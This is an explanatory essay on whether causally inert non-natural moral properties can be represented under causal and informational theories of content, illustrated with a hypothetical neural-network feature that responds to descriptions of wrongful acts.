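# Causally inert value and informational theories of evaluative content

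## Why would causally inert value be a problem for theories of representation?

Metaethics studies what moral judgements are about and whether anything makes them true. Non-naturalism, one of its main positions, holds that goodness, wrongness and other evaluative properties are real but are neither identical with nor reducible to any property that the natural and social sciences study. Most non-naturalists add that these properties are causally inert, meaning that their instances make no causal difference to anything. In the philosophy of mind, many philosophers explain what a thought is about by what causes it. On this view, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. But if wrongness never causes anything, it never causes a thought, and it becomes hard to see how a thought, or a state inside a machine, could be about wrongness.

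### What Moore claimed

Modern non-naturalism goes back to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica*. In its first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore (1903) argued that good is simple and so cannot be defined, since by a definition he meant a statement of a thing's parts. A horse can be defined this way because it has parts, but good has none. He compared good with yellow. A physicist can measure the light vibrations that reach the eye when someone sees yellow, but those vibrations are not what the person means by "yellow". Similarly, even if everything good were also pleasant, goodness would not be the same thing as pleasantness. Moore called confusing the two the naturalistic fallacy.

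Moore relies mainly on the open question argument, which he applies to any proposed definition of "good", for instance that the good is what we desire to desire. A person who knows that she desires to desire something can still wonder, without being confused, whether it is good. Nobody who knows that a man is a bachelor can wonder in that way whether he is unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" and the proposed definition stand for two different things.

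The argument is weaker than its fame suggests. A naturalist who accepts the definition will deny that the question is open, so Moore seems to assume what he wants to prove. *Moral Non-Naturalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more careful version, in which the question seems open to competent speakers and the simplest explanation is that it is open. But a competent speaker could once have wondered, without confusion, whether water was H2O, even though water is H2O. The argument also does not count against naturalists who think that goodness is both natural and irreducible.

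Moore's account of what makes a property natural does not mention causes. In "Naturalistic Ethics", the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he defines nature as the subject matter of the natural sciences and psychology, including everything that has existed, exists or will exist in time. He counts a property as natural if we can imagine it existing by itself in time, and not merely as a property of some object. He thought that most ordinary properties pass this test, because they are more like parts of an object than labels attached to it, but that good fails. In a later chapter, "Metaphysical Ethics", he put goodness in the same class as numbers. Two things may exist, but "two itself does not exist and never can", and likewise good things exist in time while goodness does not.

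Moore did not infer from his test that value is causally inert, and the test would not have supported that inference. Although causes act at particular times, a property that cannot exist in time by itself can still make a causal difference. A penny's roundness cannot exist in time by itself, for example, but the penny rolls because it is round. Moore's colleague C. D. Broad had objected that the the test excludes a penny's roundness and brownness too, and by 1942 Moore had given the test up.

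Causal inertness became part of non-naturalism through later ways of distinguishing natural properties from non-natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists eight marks that philosophers have used to make this distinction, including the power to cause things, which it associates with David Lewis's work of 1983. That mark has since become standard. In *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, Suikkanen (2017) lists "causally inert" first among the features of the non-naturalist's properties, before our knowing about them a priori (without relying on experience) and their lying outside the sciences. In *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*, Werner (2020) makes causal inefficacy part of the definition of non-naturalism, though he notes that Graham Oddie is an exception. The claim that value is irreducible and the claim that it causes nothing therefore have different origins, and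 a philosopher could hold the first without the second.

### How value depends on everything else

Non-naturalists accept that value depends on the ordinary facts. If one bank manager's embezzlement is wrong, then so is any act exactly like it in every other respect. Philosophers use the term supervenience for the general principle that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this usage to R. M. Hare in 1952. Moore had already held a version of the principle. In a passage that *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value* quotes, he wrote that if a thing has intrinsic value to a certain degree, anything exactly like it must have that value to the same degree. The ordinary properties on which the value depends, here the theft, the deceit and the losses to depositors, are called the base properties.

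Suikkanen explains that supervenience makes goodness necessarily coextensive with a natural property, meaning that no possible thing could have one without the other. This matters a good deal for representation. Suppose a description, D1, lists every natural property that one possible good thing has and every one it lacks, and D2, D3 and so on up to Dn do the same for every other possible good thing. Every good thing then has the natural property of being D1 or D2 or … or Dn. Nothing else has it, because supervenience rules out two things that share all their natural properties but differ in value. Frank Jackson argues that properties related in this way are identical, but non-naturalists reply that goodness and the natural property are distinct.

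### What it is for a state to be about something

A state's content is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is accurate and when it is mistaken. Each occurrence of a type of state, such as the thought that a dog is near, is called a tokening. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with the basic idea that such thoughts are about dogs because dogs cause their tokenings. A photograph of one of two identical twins makes the idea attractive. It is a photograph of Judy rather than her sister Trudy because Judy helped to cause it, even though the picture looks equally like both.

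The basic idea needs refining because a distant fox or a blow to the head might also produce the "dog" state. Causal theorists therefore say that the property must cause the state in the right way, but they disagree about what that way is. On informational theories, which are closely related, a state represents a property because its occurrence carries information about that property, much as a tree's rings carry information about its age.

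Philosophers in both camps want to explain content without presupposing it. A theory that does this should also apply outside the brain. If someone built a genuinely thinking computer, some of its internal components would, on these theories, have content because they met purely physical conditions.

The philosopher Paul Grice used "non-natural" to describe a way of meaning something, whereas Moore used it to describe a property, goodness. In Grice's terms, Colleen's spots naturally mean measles only if she has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" has non-natural meaning and can be false, and thoughts are like the sentence in this respect. A thought about a dog therefore has non-natural meaning, even though dogs are natural things. Causal theorists hope to show that non-natural meaning arises from natural causes, but this has no bearing on whether goodness is a natural property.

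### The argument

With these pieces in place, the difficulty takes the form of a short argument.

1. A state represents a property only if instances of that property cause tokenings of the state.
2. Evaluative properties are non-natural.
3. Non-natural properties cause nothing.
4. So no state represents an evaluative property.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Werner states a simple causal theory on which a concept refers to a property if, and only if, the property tends to cause tokenings of the concept. The first premise is just the "only if" half of this theory. Adding further requirements to deal with the fox and the blow to the head therefore doesn't avoid the argument, as long as causation remains one of the requirements.

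The argument rules out a state that represents the wrongness of a theft over and above the theft itself. It is compatible with some things being good or wrong, since goodness could be as real as Moore thought even if no mind could represent it. It also allows for thought about base properties. Pain, theft and broken promises have causes and effects, so a state could represent any of them.

The problem about content also differs from a much better-known objection to non-naturalism, which concerns knowledge. If moral properties are inert, it is hard to explain why anyone's moral beliefs would match them except by luck, and a large literature asks whether non-naturalists can do so. Werner distinguishes the two worries by their consequences. If the worry about knowledge is correct, all our moral beliefs might be unjustified, but they would still be about moral properties and could be true. The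 worry about content implies that we have no beliefs about moral properties at all.

A state has to be about wrongness before it can be reliable or unreliable about it, so the question of content comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the worry about content "even more fundamental" than the one about knowledge, and says it has only recently begun to get the attention it deserves.

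Moore's own writing shows how easy it is to overlook the question of how thoughts come to be about goodness. He did address how we know what is good. According to *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we recognise the basic truths about what is good as self-evident, by a kind of direct insight. On content, he only observed in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that whenever a person asks whether something is good, "he has before his mind the unique object" that Moore meant by the word. He did not explain how it came to be before anyone's mind. Werner, who adopts David Enoch's statement of the problem, illustrates the gap with his cat, Zooey. Werner sees Zooey often, and a causal chain runs from Zooey to Werner's beliefs about him. No such chain seems to run from goodness to a belief about goodness.

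### A feature that responds to wrongful acts

The problem is easier to examine in an artificial neural network than in a human mind, because we feel that we simply know what our own thoughts are about. When a network processes text, its internal units activate to varying degrees. A feature is a pattern in those activations, often a direction in the network's activation space, that responds to some recognisable aspect of the input. Suppose a network has a feature, W, that is active when the network processes descriptions of wrongful acts and mostly inactive otherwise.

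Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, describes someone who rounds a corner and sees a group of youths pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. The onlooker does not have to work anything out; as Harman puts it, "you can see that it is wrong". He used the case to ask whether the actual wrongness helps explain the onlooker's reaction. W becomes active when the network is given a written account of the same scene.

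Does W represent wrongness? The causes of its activity include the words of the passage and the training that shaped the network's internal connections. Harman made up the scene of the burning cat, but that poses no special difficulty. A feature that responds to stories about fire can still be causally connected to real fires, because real fires led people to write about fire, and some of that writing could have ended up in the training text. If wrongness is inert, it has no such connection to W, because it has never caused anyone to write anything. What people have written about cruelty and wrongness was caused by cruel acts and by their beliefs about wrongness.

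An experimenter also could not find out by removing the wrongness and holding the rest of the scene fixed, because wrongness supervenes on the scene's base properties. A version in which the act is not wrong must differ in those properties too, perhaps because the cat is a toy, and W could be responding to that difference.

What W represents determines what counts as an error. Suppose W also becomes active in response to a description of a surgeon cutting open a patient to save her life. This is a mistake if W represents wrongness, but it may not be if W represents violence to a body. Until something settles which of these W represents, calling it accurate or inaccurate has no definite meaning, however carefully we count the cases in which it is active.

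Someone who wants W, or a human thought, to represent wrongness can resist the argument in several ways. They can deny that value is inert and hold that the wrongness of the youths' act contributes to what happens next, including what observers think. They can also argue that the causal condition is too strong. It appears to rule out thoughts about numbers as well, and Harman himself remarks that we cannot be in causal contact with the number 12, so perhaps a state can carry information about a property that never causes it. A naturalist will reject the second premise and identify wrongness with some property that has effects, but must then say which property that is. A non-naturalist might instead look for something other than causation to fix content, such as the role a moral concept plays in deciding what to do.

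The remaining option is to accept the conclusion that W represents no evaluative property, and neither does the onlooker's thought that the burning of the cat is wrong. The thought might still have a use. Harman describes a moderate form of nihilism, the doctrine that there are no moral facts, on which moral judgements express feelings and do not describe anything. Asking which property they represent would then be like asking which property "Alas!" represents.

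## Are non-natural evaluative properties really causally inert?

Most non-naturalists grant the third premise of the argument, that non-natural properties cause nothing. But in ordinary speech, people say that the injustice of a verdict started a riot, or that a father's cruelty drove his children away, and they seem to be treating evaluative properties as causes. Philosophers who think value is inert have to explain such remarks away, usually by saying that something else was the cause.

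### Harman's challenge

Harman compared the onlooker who sees the burning cat with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton". We explain the physicist's thought by assuming that a proton really did pass through the chamber and leave the trail. Harman argued that we can explain the onlooker's thought using only facts about what the youths are doing and about her psychology, including her upbringing and the moral principles she accepts. Someone who grew up believing that cruelty to animals is wrong will think the act is wrong when she sees the cat burn, whether or not it is, so we don't need its wrongness to explain her thought.

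Harman's conclusion was about evidence, and it doesn't show that wrongness is inert. We could in principle explain a flood by tracing every water molecule without mentioning the storm, but the storm would still have caused the flood. To show that wrongness is inert, we need a further principle that rules out a second, higher-level cause when the lower-level cause is sufficient. Jaegwon Kim supplies one in his work in the philosophy of mind.

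### The exclusion argument

Kim aimed his argument at philosophers who think that mental properties depend on physical properties without being identical to them, but it extends easily to value. Suppose the wrongness of the burning helps to cause the onlooker's belief. The flames, the light reaching her eyes and the state of her brain are already a sufficient physical cause of that belief. Kim held that an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless the two overdetermine it, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. It is hard to believe that every moral belief is overdetermined. So wrongness is either identical with part of the physical cause or does not help to cause the belief, and non-naturalists reject the first option.

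This reasoning would make almost everything inert. Being a dog, being in pain and being a storm also depend on lower-level physical properties. If such properties exclude wrongness as a cause, they also exclude being a dog, and then nothing ever causes a "dog" thought by being a dog. A causal theory of content would then imply that no state represents dogs. A causal theorist therefore can't use Kim's argument to establish the third premise without losing the example that made her theory attractive. She could try identifying being a dog with some very complicated physical property, but many philosophers have preferred to look for a flaw in the argument.

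Karen Bennett gives a plausible reason to deny that an act's wrongness and its base properties overdetermine its effects. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if each could have occurred without the other and the effect would still have followed. The two gunmen meet this condition, but the burning and its wrongness don't, because supervenience guarantees that any act with exactly the burning's base properties is wrong. Non-naturalists accept supervenience, so they can use this reasoning too. But it only removes an objection to wrongness being a cause, since a property could depend on its base in this way and still cause nothing.

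The answer also depends heavily on how closely value is connected to its base. Philosophers who say that brain states realise pain can at least begin to explain why the two go together. Crow (2014) says in *Knowing the Non-natural* that moral realists treat it as "a brute metaphysical fact" that certain base properties give rise to certain moral ones. If the connection is brute, wrongness looks like something separate that happens to be inseparable from the act, so it is less obvious that wrongness helps cause what the act causes.

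Russ Shafer-Landau, a non-naturalist, ties moral properties more closely to natural ones. On his view, as *A critical examination of a non-naturalist's explanation of moral supervenience* describes it, natural properties realise and exhaustively constitute moral properties, much as physical properties realise mental ones. That thesis also argues that Kim's charge of overdetermination fails on several readings of what moral properties cause. But *What is Moorean Non-naturalism* notes that if natural properties fully constitute moral ones, natural facts presumably account in full for moral facts, and some philosophers would then no longer call the position non-naturalist. A closer tie between wrongness and its natural base therefore makes it easier to credit wrongness with the base's effects, but harder to see it as the kind of property Moore had in mind.

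### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist, answered Harman by asking what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. Given supervenience, the scene would have had to differ in some other way. Perhaps the youths would have been burning a toy, or cremating a pet that had already died. The onlooker, who can see what is going on, would then not have thought they were doing wrong. So her belief does depend on the wrongness. Sturgeon argued similarly that Hitler would not have done what he did if he had not been morally depraved.

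Harman's defender will want to hold the scene fixed, with the same cat and gasoline, and imagine only that burning the cat is not wrong. The onlooker would then still have believed that it was wrong. Sturgeon replied that this amounts to imagining that our moral theory is false, and that the same test gives the same result in physics. If we hold the vapour trail fixed and imagine that physics is mistaken and there are no protons, a physicist who had learned the mistaken theory would still think "There goes a proton". Whichever way we make the comparison, we don't find the contrast that Harman wanted between ethics and physics.

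Sturgeon's test works well against Harman, but it doesn't yet show that wrongness is a cause. Suppose a child sits down on a seesaw and tips it. If her shadow had been missing because she was missing, the seesaw would have stayed level, even though her shadow didn't tip it. Anything that depends on a real cause can pass the test if we remove it by removing that cause. A better test is to remove the shadow but keep the child, which we can do by waiting for a cloud. We can't test wrongness this way because we can't remove it and leave the act as it was.

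A non-naturalist may be able to borrow the reply. She accepts supervenience, and Sturgeon's claims about what would have happened require little more than that. Whether she can also say that wrongness explains things depends on what she means by "non-natural". Sturgeon argues, for example, that the oppressiveness of slavery helps to explain the growth of the American anti-slavery movement between the Revolutionary War and the Civil War. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-naturalism notes, this strategy is unavailable to anyone who defines non-natural properties as those that scientific explanations never invoke. It may be available to someone who defines them differently, for example as properties that play no part in making things similar.

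Sturgeon took the causal role of moral properties to be the best reason for thinking them natural. If "natural" simply means "conferring causal powers", he is right by definition, and showing that wrongness has effects would refute the argument's second premise but not its third. If a natural property is instead one that is identical with, or reducible to, something the sciences study, a non-natural property might have effects. The inertness of non-natural value is open to dispute only on this definition.

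### Causes at the right level of generality

Stephen Yablo argued that the more general of two properties is sometimes the better cause. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. Scarlet is a determinate of red, meaning a specific way of being red, and red is the corresponding determinable. By the reasoning of the exclusion argument, the triangle's being scarlet was enough for the peck, so its being red contributed nothing. Yablo thought its being red was the better cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so the extra detail in being scarlet made no difference.

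His test compares properties two at a time. Red "screens off" scarlet from the peck, because if the triangle had been red without being scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked. Being coloured doesn't screen off red, because the pigeon would have ignored a triangle of some other colour. Red is therefore proportional to the peck, because it is specific enough to cause it and no more specific than necessary.

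Some philosophers resist the step from such comparisons to causation. In *Causation and Determinable Properties*, Crane describes a conflict between two good arguments, one that determinables such as red can be causes and another that only the most determinate properties can. He resolves it by denying any straightforward link between what would have happened and the causal efficacy of determinables. Without that link, the fact that the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson doesn't show that redness caused the pecking.

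Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, gives wrongness roughly the role that Yablo gives to red. He is mainly defending moral knowledge, and he points out that the leading theories of knowledge don't require a causal connection. But he also thinks nobody has shown moral properties to be inert. Most effects have many causes, at different levels of generality, so even if the physical facts caused the onlooker's belief, the wrongness may have caused it too. He adds that wrongness may be the better candidate, because a physical description has to be fairly specific to be sufficient for the belief, and the onlooker would have formed the same belief if the details had been slightly different.

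Williamson puts the point in terms of correlation across possible cases, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an onlooker witnesses a hundred acts, of which twenty are wrong. She judges eighteen of those twenty to be wrong, along with two of the eighty that are not. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between an act's being wrong and her judging it wrong is about 0.88. A physical description of the cat's burning, precise down to the position of the flames, fits only one of the hundred acts. She judged that act wrong, but she also judged wrong nineteen acts that the description doesn't fit, so its correlation with her judgement is only 0.20.

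The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a very specific description is the weakest rival to wrongness. Supervenience gives us a much stronger one, the long disjunction of natural descriptions that is necessarily coextensive with wrongness. It applies to the same twenty acts as wrongness, so its correlation with her judgement is also 0.88. A simpler natural property may do better still. Suppose the sight of someone suffering for no benefit triggers her judgement, and she saw this in exactly the twenty acts she judged wrong, including the two mistakes. The correlation between this property and her judgement is then 1. So when an observer makes mistakes, the natural property she reacts to can fit her judgements more closely than wrongness does.

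Williamson could reply that wrongness need not be the best candidate in order to be one of the causes. That is reasonable where one candidate is more specific than the other, as scarlet is more specific than red, but less convincing where the two are necessarily coextensive. A machine might sort flat, straight-edged tiles by counting their corners. Every tile with three corners also has three sides, so both properties correlate perfectly with where the tile ends up, even though the machine detects only corners. Knowing how a mechanism operates can therefore settle which of two inseparable properties is the cause when correlation can't. The mechanism in the onlooker's case consists of light, sound, memory and habit, all of which appear to respond to base properties.

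Williamson's view of properties also limits what a follower of Moore can take from him. He treats a moral property as an intension, which specifies the things a word such as "wrong" applies to in each possible situation. If a property is nothing more than that, then wrongness and the long natural disjunction are one property, because they apply to the same things in every possible situation, and the question of which one caused the belief does not arise. A non-naturalist who insists that they are two properties needs a separate argument that wrongness has effects of its own.

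Williamson says that how causation relates to correlation is controversial, and he concludes only that our current understanding of causation gives no good basis for denying that wrongness can cause belief. That more modest conclusion survives these objections, and it puts the burden of argument on those who say that value is inert.

### Oddie's efficacious values

Graham Oddie goes further and holds that value has effects. In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), he defends "robust realism", on which facts about value are mind-independent, irreducible and causally efficacious. He thinks value affects us through desire. For Oddie, to desire something is to experience it as good, in roughly the way that seeing a rose is experiencing it as red. When all goes well, the thing's goodness produces the desire, and the desire can then justify the belief that the thing is good.

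This gives the non-naturalist the kind of causal chain she seemed to lack, from goodness to desire and from desire to belief. It also raises the question of how goodness could start the chain when the natural properties it depends on seem able to do so alone. According to Chappell (2007), in a review also titled *Value, Reality and Desire*, Oddie answers by drawing on Yablo, who suggested that a thought, such as the thought of cream cheese, may be a non-physical determinable whose physical determinates are brain states. Oddie applies the same idea to value, so that goodness stands to a thing's natural properties as red stands to scarlet.

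If the analogy holds, goodness no more competes with pleasantness than red competes with scarlet. But scarlet and crimson differ in colour, and each is simply a way of being red. The wrongness of a burning and the wrongness of a broken promise don't seem to be two shades of one quality, and the acts differ in many ways that have nothing to do with morality. And if being a burning for fun is simply a way of being wrong, as being scarlet is a way of being red, it is unclear what wrongness adds to the natural facts. Oddie does want it to add something. In a later paper, *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy and Entanglement* (2017), he rejects naturalism, which he defines as the view that a complete specification of the natural facts is a complete specification of the world.

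Oddie also has a test for which concepts pick out real properties, which might help to separate goodness from the disjunction of natural descriptions that always accompanies it. He places possible cases in a space where similar cases lie close together. A concept picks out a property if it is convex, meaning that whenever it applies to two cases, it applies to every case on the line between them. Although a scattered list of natural descriptions could be expected to fail, goodness and the disjunction apply to exactly the same possible cases, so in any one such space they occupy the same region and pass or fail together. To tell them apart, Oddie would need to measure similarity in value separately from natural similarity, and a naturalist may well not grant him that. Chappell objects on different grounds that there are so many lines of similarity between cases that nearly every moral concept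 passes.

Chappell's other objections concern desire. Iago recognises that Othello is good and hates him for it, which suggests that someone can experience goodness without desiring it. This is a problem for the claim that desires are experiences of value, but not for the claim that value has effects. If Iago hates Othello because of his goodness, then that goodness has had an effect, though not the one Oddie's theory predicts.

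### Can anyone change an act's value and nothing else?

Interventionist accounts of causation, which James Woodward has developed in most detail, may offer a more exact test. On these accounts, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, while holding fixed any other causes that might independently produce the change. For example, turning a thermostat's dial causes a room to warm up because turning it changes the temperature while the windows and the weather stay the same. The test is hard to apply to value because nobody can change whether the burning is wrong while holding its base properties fixed, as the test requires.

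Read strictly, the test therefore doesn't support the efficacy of wrongness. It doesn't support the efficacy of pain or redness either, since nobody can remove a triangle's redness and leave it scarlet. Woodward later proposed relaxing the requirement, so that experimenters needn't hold fixed the properties on which the tested property supervenes. Wrongness can then pass, because replacing the cat with a toy changes both the wrongness and the onlooker's belief. But the relaxed test is too easy to pass. Suppose that every wrong act necessarily displeased a god who never did anything about it. We could change the god's displeasure only by changing the act, which would also change the onlooker's belief. The displeasure would then pass the test despite having no effects, so passing doesn't show that value is causally efficacious.

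There is also a more practical difficulty, which is that the effect of making an act wrong depends on how we make it wrong. Total cholesterol is similar. It includes a kind that raises the risk of heart disease and a kind that does not, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind went up. If we made a harmless act wrong by adding visible cruelty, the onlooker would notice, but if we made it wrong by supposing that it breaks a promise somebody made years ago to a person who is not there, she would notice nothing. Redness is easier to handle, since the pigeon pecks however we make the triangle red.

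A defender of efficacy can restrict the claim to cases in which the onlooker knows the relevant facts and is a decent judge of them. Then she would believe the act was wrong whatever made it wrong, and wrongness again seems similar to redness. Williamson's argument needs a similar restriction, because he claims a good correlation between moral belief and moral truth only within some region of the possible cases. Even in the restricted cases, the onlooker's knowledge of the base properties comes between the wrongness and her belief, and someone who thinks value is inert will say that this knowledge, not the wrongness, causes the belief.

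### Why most non-naturalists accept inertness

Crow reports that most non-naturalists regard causal impotence as a distinguishing feature of moral properties. Their usual reason is close to Harman's. When naturalists such as Sturgeon say that Hitler's depravity helps to explain the Holocaust, non-naturalists reply that his hatred and other psychological traits explain it, and that his depravity is a result of those traits. Crow notes that accepting inertness has drawbacks. It rules out inferring moral facts as the best explanation of what we observe, and it seems to rule out perceiving them, since we see a tree only because light from its surface reaches our eyes.

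Non-naturalists can accept these drawbacks because they think value has a different role. *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* answers the complaint that non-natural properties are causally disconnected from our lives. It holds that these properties mark which natural properties are reasons, and that we should respond to those natural properties rather than to the non-natural ones. On this view, the cat's agony is the reason to stop the youths, and the agony has many effects. David Enoch argues that we can't deliberate about what to do without believing in normative facts, and that this is as good a ground for believing in them as their explaining something would be.

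Baysan (2026), in *Evaluative properties and their non-causal powers*, argues that evaluative properties confer non-causal powers. A café's being good, for example, gives it the power to generate reasons, such as a reason to go there. This power is non-causal because exercising it does not consist in a causal change. Baysan adds that the café's pleasantness and its goodness need not compete to provide the reason, since one depends on the other. The same point about dependence weakened the exclusion argument.

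None of these proposals makes value a cause of a belief or a network feature. A philosopher who adopts one of them and adds nothing further has accepted the third premise and will have to reject the first.

Crow argues that abstract entities can cause a person's intuitions when she reflects in the right way, a thesis he calls radical. Even if he is right, it is not obvious that this would satisfy the first premise, which requires instances of a property to cause the state. An abstract entity that causes a philosopher's intuition is different from an instance of wrongness, such as the wrongness of what the youths did to the cat.

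### If value does have effects

If wrongness has effects, the third premise is false and the argument fails. W, the network feature that responds to descriptions of wrongful acts, would then have the causal link to wrongness that it seemed to lack. The wrongness of actual cruelty would be one cause of what people wrote about cruelty, and therefore of the training that shaped the network.

The first premise gives only a necessary condition, however, so meeting it would not show that W represents wrongness. The pain, the malice and the long natural disjunction would be at least as plausible as causes of W's activity, and a theory of content would have to explain which of the candidates W represents. Williamson's argument helps less here than it first appears to, because it starts from a belief about wrongness and looks for what correlates with it. A theory of content has to explain what the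 belief is about, so it must start from a brain state or a pattern of activation and identify the property that goes with it. For the onlooker who witnessed a hundred acts, the property that fitted best was suffering for no benefit, and on that interpretation her two mistakes would count as correct.

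## Which theories of content require the represented property to be a cause?

The argument's first premise is that a state represents a property only if instances of that property cause tokenings of the state. Few philosophers have defended exactly that claim. Causal theorists all add conditions to the idea that a thought is about what causes it, and these conditions change how a property must be connected to the state. Some of the resulting theories still imply that inert properties can't be represented, while others don't require the represented property to be a cause.

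### The disjunction problem

*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) describes a problem that these theories answer in different ways. Suppose again that a fox at dusk can cause the same state as a dog. Intuitively, the state represents dogs, and a person who enters it because of a fox has made a mistake. But the simple causal theory gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "dog or fox at dusk" as the content of the state. If anything, it favours the disjunction, because the state correlates better with the disjunction than with either of its parts. On that interpretation, the person who saw the fox made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that can cause the state, so it could never misrepresent.

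Foxes are not the only things besides dogs that can cause thoughts of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories lists a dose of LSD, a brain tumour, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", and the pattern that a dog projects onto the retina, which is a link in every causal chain from a seen dog to the thought of a dog. A theory has to exclude all of these while keeping the dog, and it can't do so by appealing to what the state means, because that is what the theory is meant to explain.

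Feature W raises the same problem when it becomes active for a surgeon cutting open a patient. It is even harder to decide whether W represents wrongness or the long disjunction of natural descriptions. A fox can appear without a dog, so we can check which of the two a state tracks. But wrongness and the disjunction always occur together, so a condition that excludes foxes may not separate the two.

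### Normal conditions

Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started the recent debate, proposed that a state represents a thing as having some property if, under normal conditions, the thing's having that property would cause the state to be as it is. A tree normally grows one ring a year, so twelve rings represent an age of twelve, even if the tree is thirteen and missed a ring in a drought. Similarly, a person with a good view in daylight doesn't mistake foxes for dogs, so the state that dogs cause in those conditions still represents a dog when a fox causes it at dusk.

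Fodor objected that we can tell normal conditions from causes only when we already know what a device is for. The mercury in a thermometer responds to the air temperature and to whether there is a vacuum in the tube. We treat the vacuum as a background condition because people make thermometers to measure temperature. A coin in someone's pocket expands slightly with the warmth of the air and of her body. Since the coin isn't for measuring either, nothing makes one of these the relevant cause and the other a background condition.

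W meets Stampe's condition only if an act's being wrong causes W's activity in normal conditions, which never happens if wrongness is inert. The theory also doesn't help with the harder question of whether W represents wrongness or its natural counterpart, since the two occur together in both normal and abnormal conditions.

### Information without causation

Fred Dretske's theory of 1981 starts from information instead. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it, a signal r carries the information that a thing s has the property F when two conditions hold, where k is whatever the receiver already knows:

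P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that s is F if it makes it certain that s is F and the receiver's background knowledge alone does not. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes it certain that there is some. The certainty has to reflect a lawful regularity, so coincidences don't count. If two telephones happen to ring together, neither carries information about the other.

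This definition doesn't require F to cause the signal. Dretske's own examples include a barometer, which depends on present atmospheric conditions and "therefore, indirectly on the impending weather". The fall in pressure leads to both today's reading and tomorrow's storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading. A non-naturalist could similarly say that an act's base properties make it wrong and also cause W's activity. Whether W then carries information about wrongness depends on how we assign the probabilities and on whether the tie between value and its base is close enough to a law, so the inertness of wrongness doesn't settle the question by itself.

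Content requires more than information, because a thought can be false, whereas a signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. Dretske's 1981 solution relied on learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure still has the content it acquired in training, so the child has made a mistake.

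Fodor replied that nothing marks the end of learning. His more serious objection was that if an aeroplane triggers the structure after training, one would presumably have triggered it during training too, so the training tied the structure to anything that is a bird or an aeroplane. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child. But the structure's content would then depend on what the teacher intended, and intentions themselves have content.

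This exchange goes differently for a network. Its training ends when its developers stop adjusting its internal connections, and an algorithm makes the corrections without intending anything. So Dretske could appeal to what the algorithm would have corrected. But if the network learns by predicting text, the algorithm would have changed W's response to the surgeon only if that response had led to bad predictions. Even this version of the theory therefore ties W to whatever helps predict what people write.

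Dretske had a further test for separating properties that accompany each other. Every sample of water that a child encounters also contains oxygen atoms, but Dretske says her concept is about water and not oxygen because she wouldn't apply it to air or rust, which contain oxygen without being water. We could similarly test W against a simple natural property such as suffering by giving it a description of a painful but permissible operation. But the test can't separate wrongness from the long disjunction. Dretske accepts that if nothing can be F without being G, no signal can carry the information that something is F without also carrying the information that it is G. He also accepts that a person can believe the one without believing the other. A theory of belief therefore has to add something to information, and for value, that addition will have to provide most of the explanation of what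 a belief is about.

### A state's job in producing behaviour

By 1988 Dretske's theory of content relied on function. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, states it precisely. A state indicates that something is F when, given certain fixed background conditions, the probability that the thing is F is 1. The state represents that the thing is F when it has the function of indicating this. It acquires that function by coming to cause some movement because it indicates F. For example, a rat might learn to press a lever when a tone sounds. An internal state that indicates the tone comes to cause the pressing because pressing at those moments brings food, and from then on the state has the function of indicating the tone.

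The word "because" makes this theory harder to reconcile with inert value than the earlier one. Even if W accompanied wrongness with perfect reliability, that fact must also help to explain why training gave W its influence over the network's output. Training strengthened W's influence because W's activity helped to predict what people write about cruelty, theft and betrayal. If the wrongness of those acts never affected what anyone wrote, it is hard to see what their wrongness could add to this explanation.

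Ludwig objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour, which matters especially for moral thoughts. Someone who believes she has been insulted may strike back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else she believes and wants. Similarly, an onlooker who thinks the burning of the cat is wrong may intervene, call the police or walk away. We therefore can't determine the content of her thought by finding the one movement it came to cause. Dretske could say that a state acquires a role among other states instead of a link to a single movement. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could produce such a role, because reinforcement responds only to stimuli that reach the learner, not to the distant facts the state is supposed to represent.

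### Laws that depend on other laws

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem, which he developed between 1987 and 1990, doesn't mention learning or functions. His idea was that foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing them, nobody would take a fox for a dog, but if foxes stopped causing them, dogs would carry on as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the theory as three conditions that together are enough for a symbol "X" to mean X:

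1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else, Y, causes "X"s by being Y, it does so only because Xs cause them, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so it is not a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

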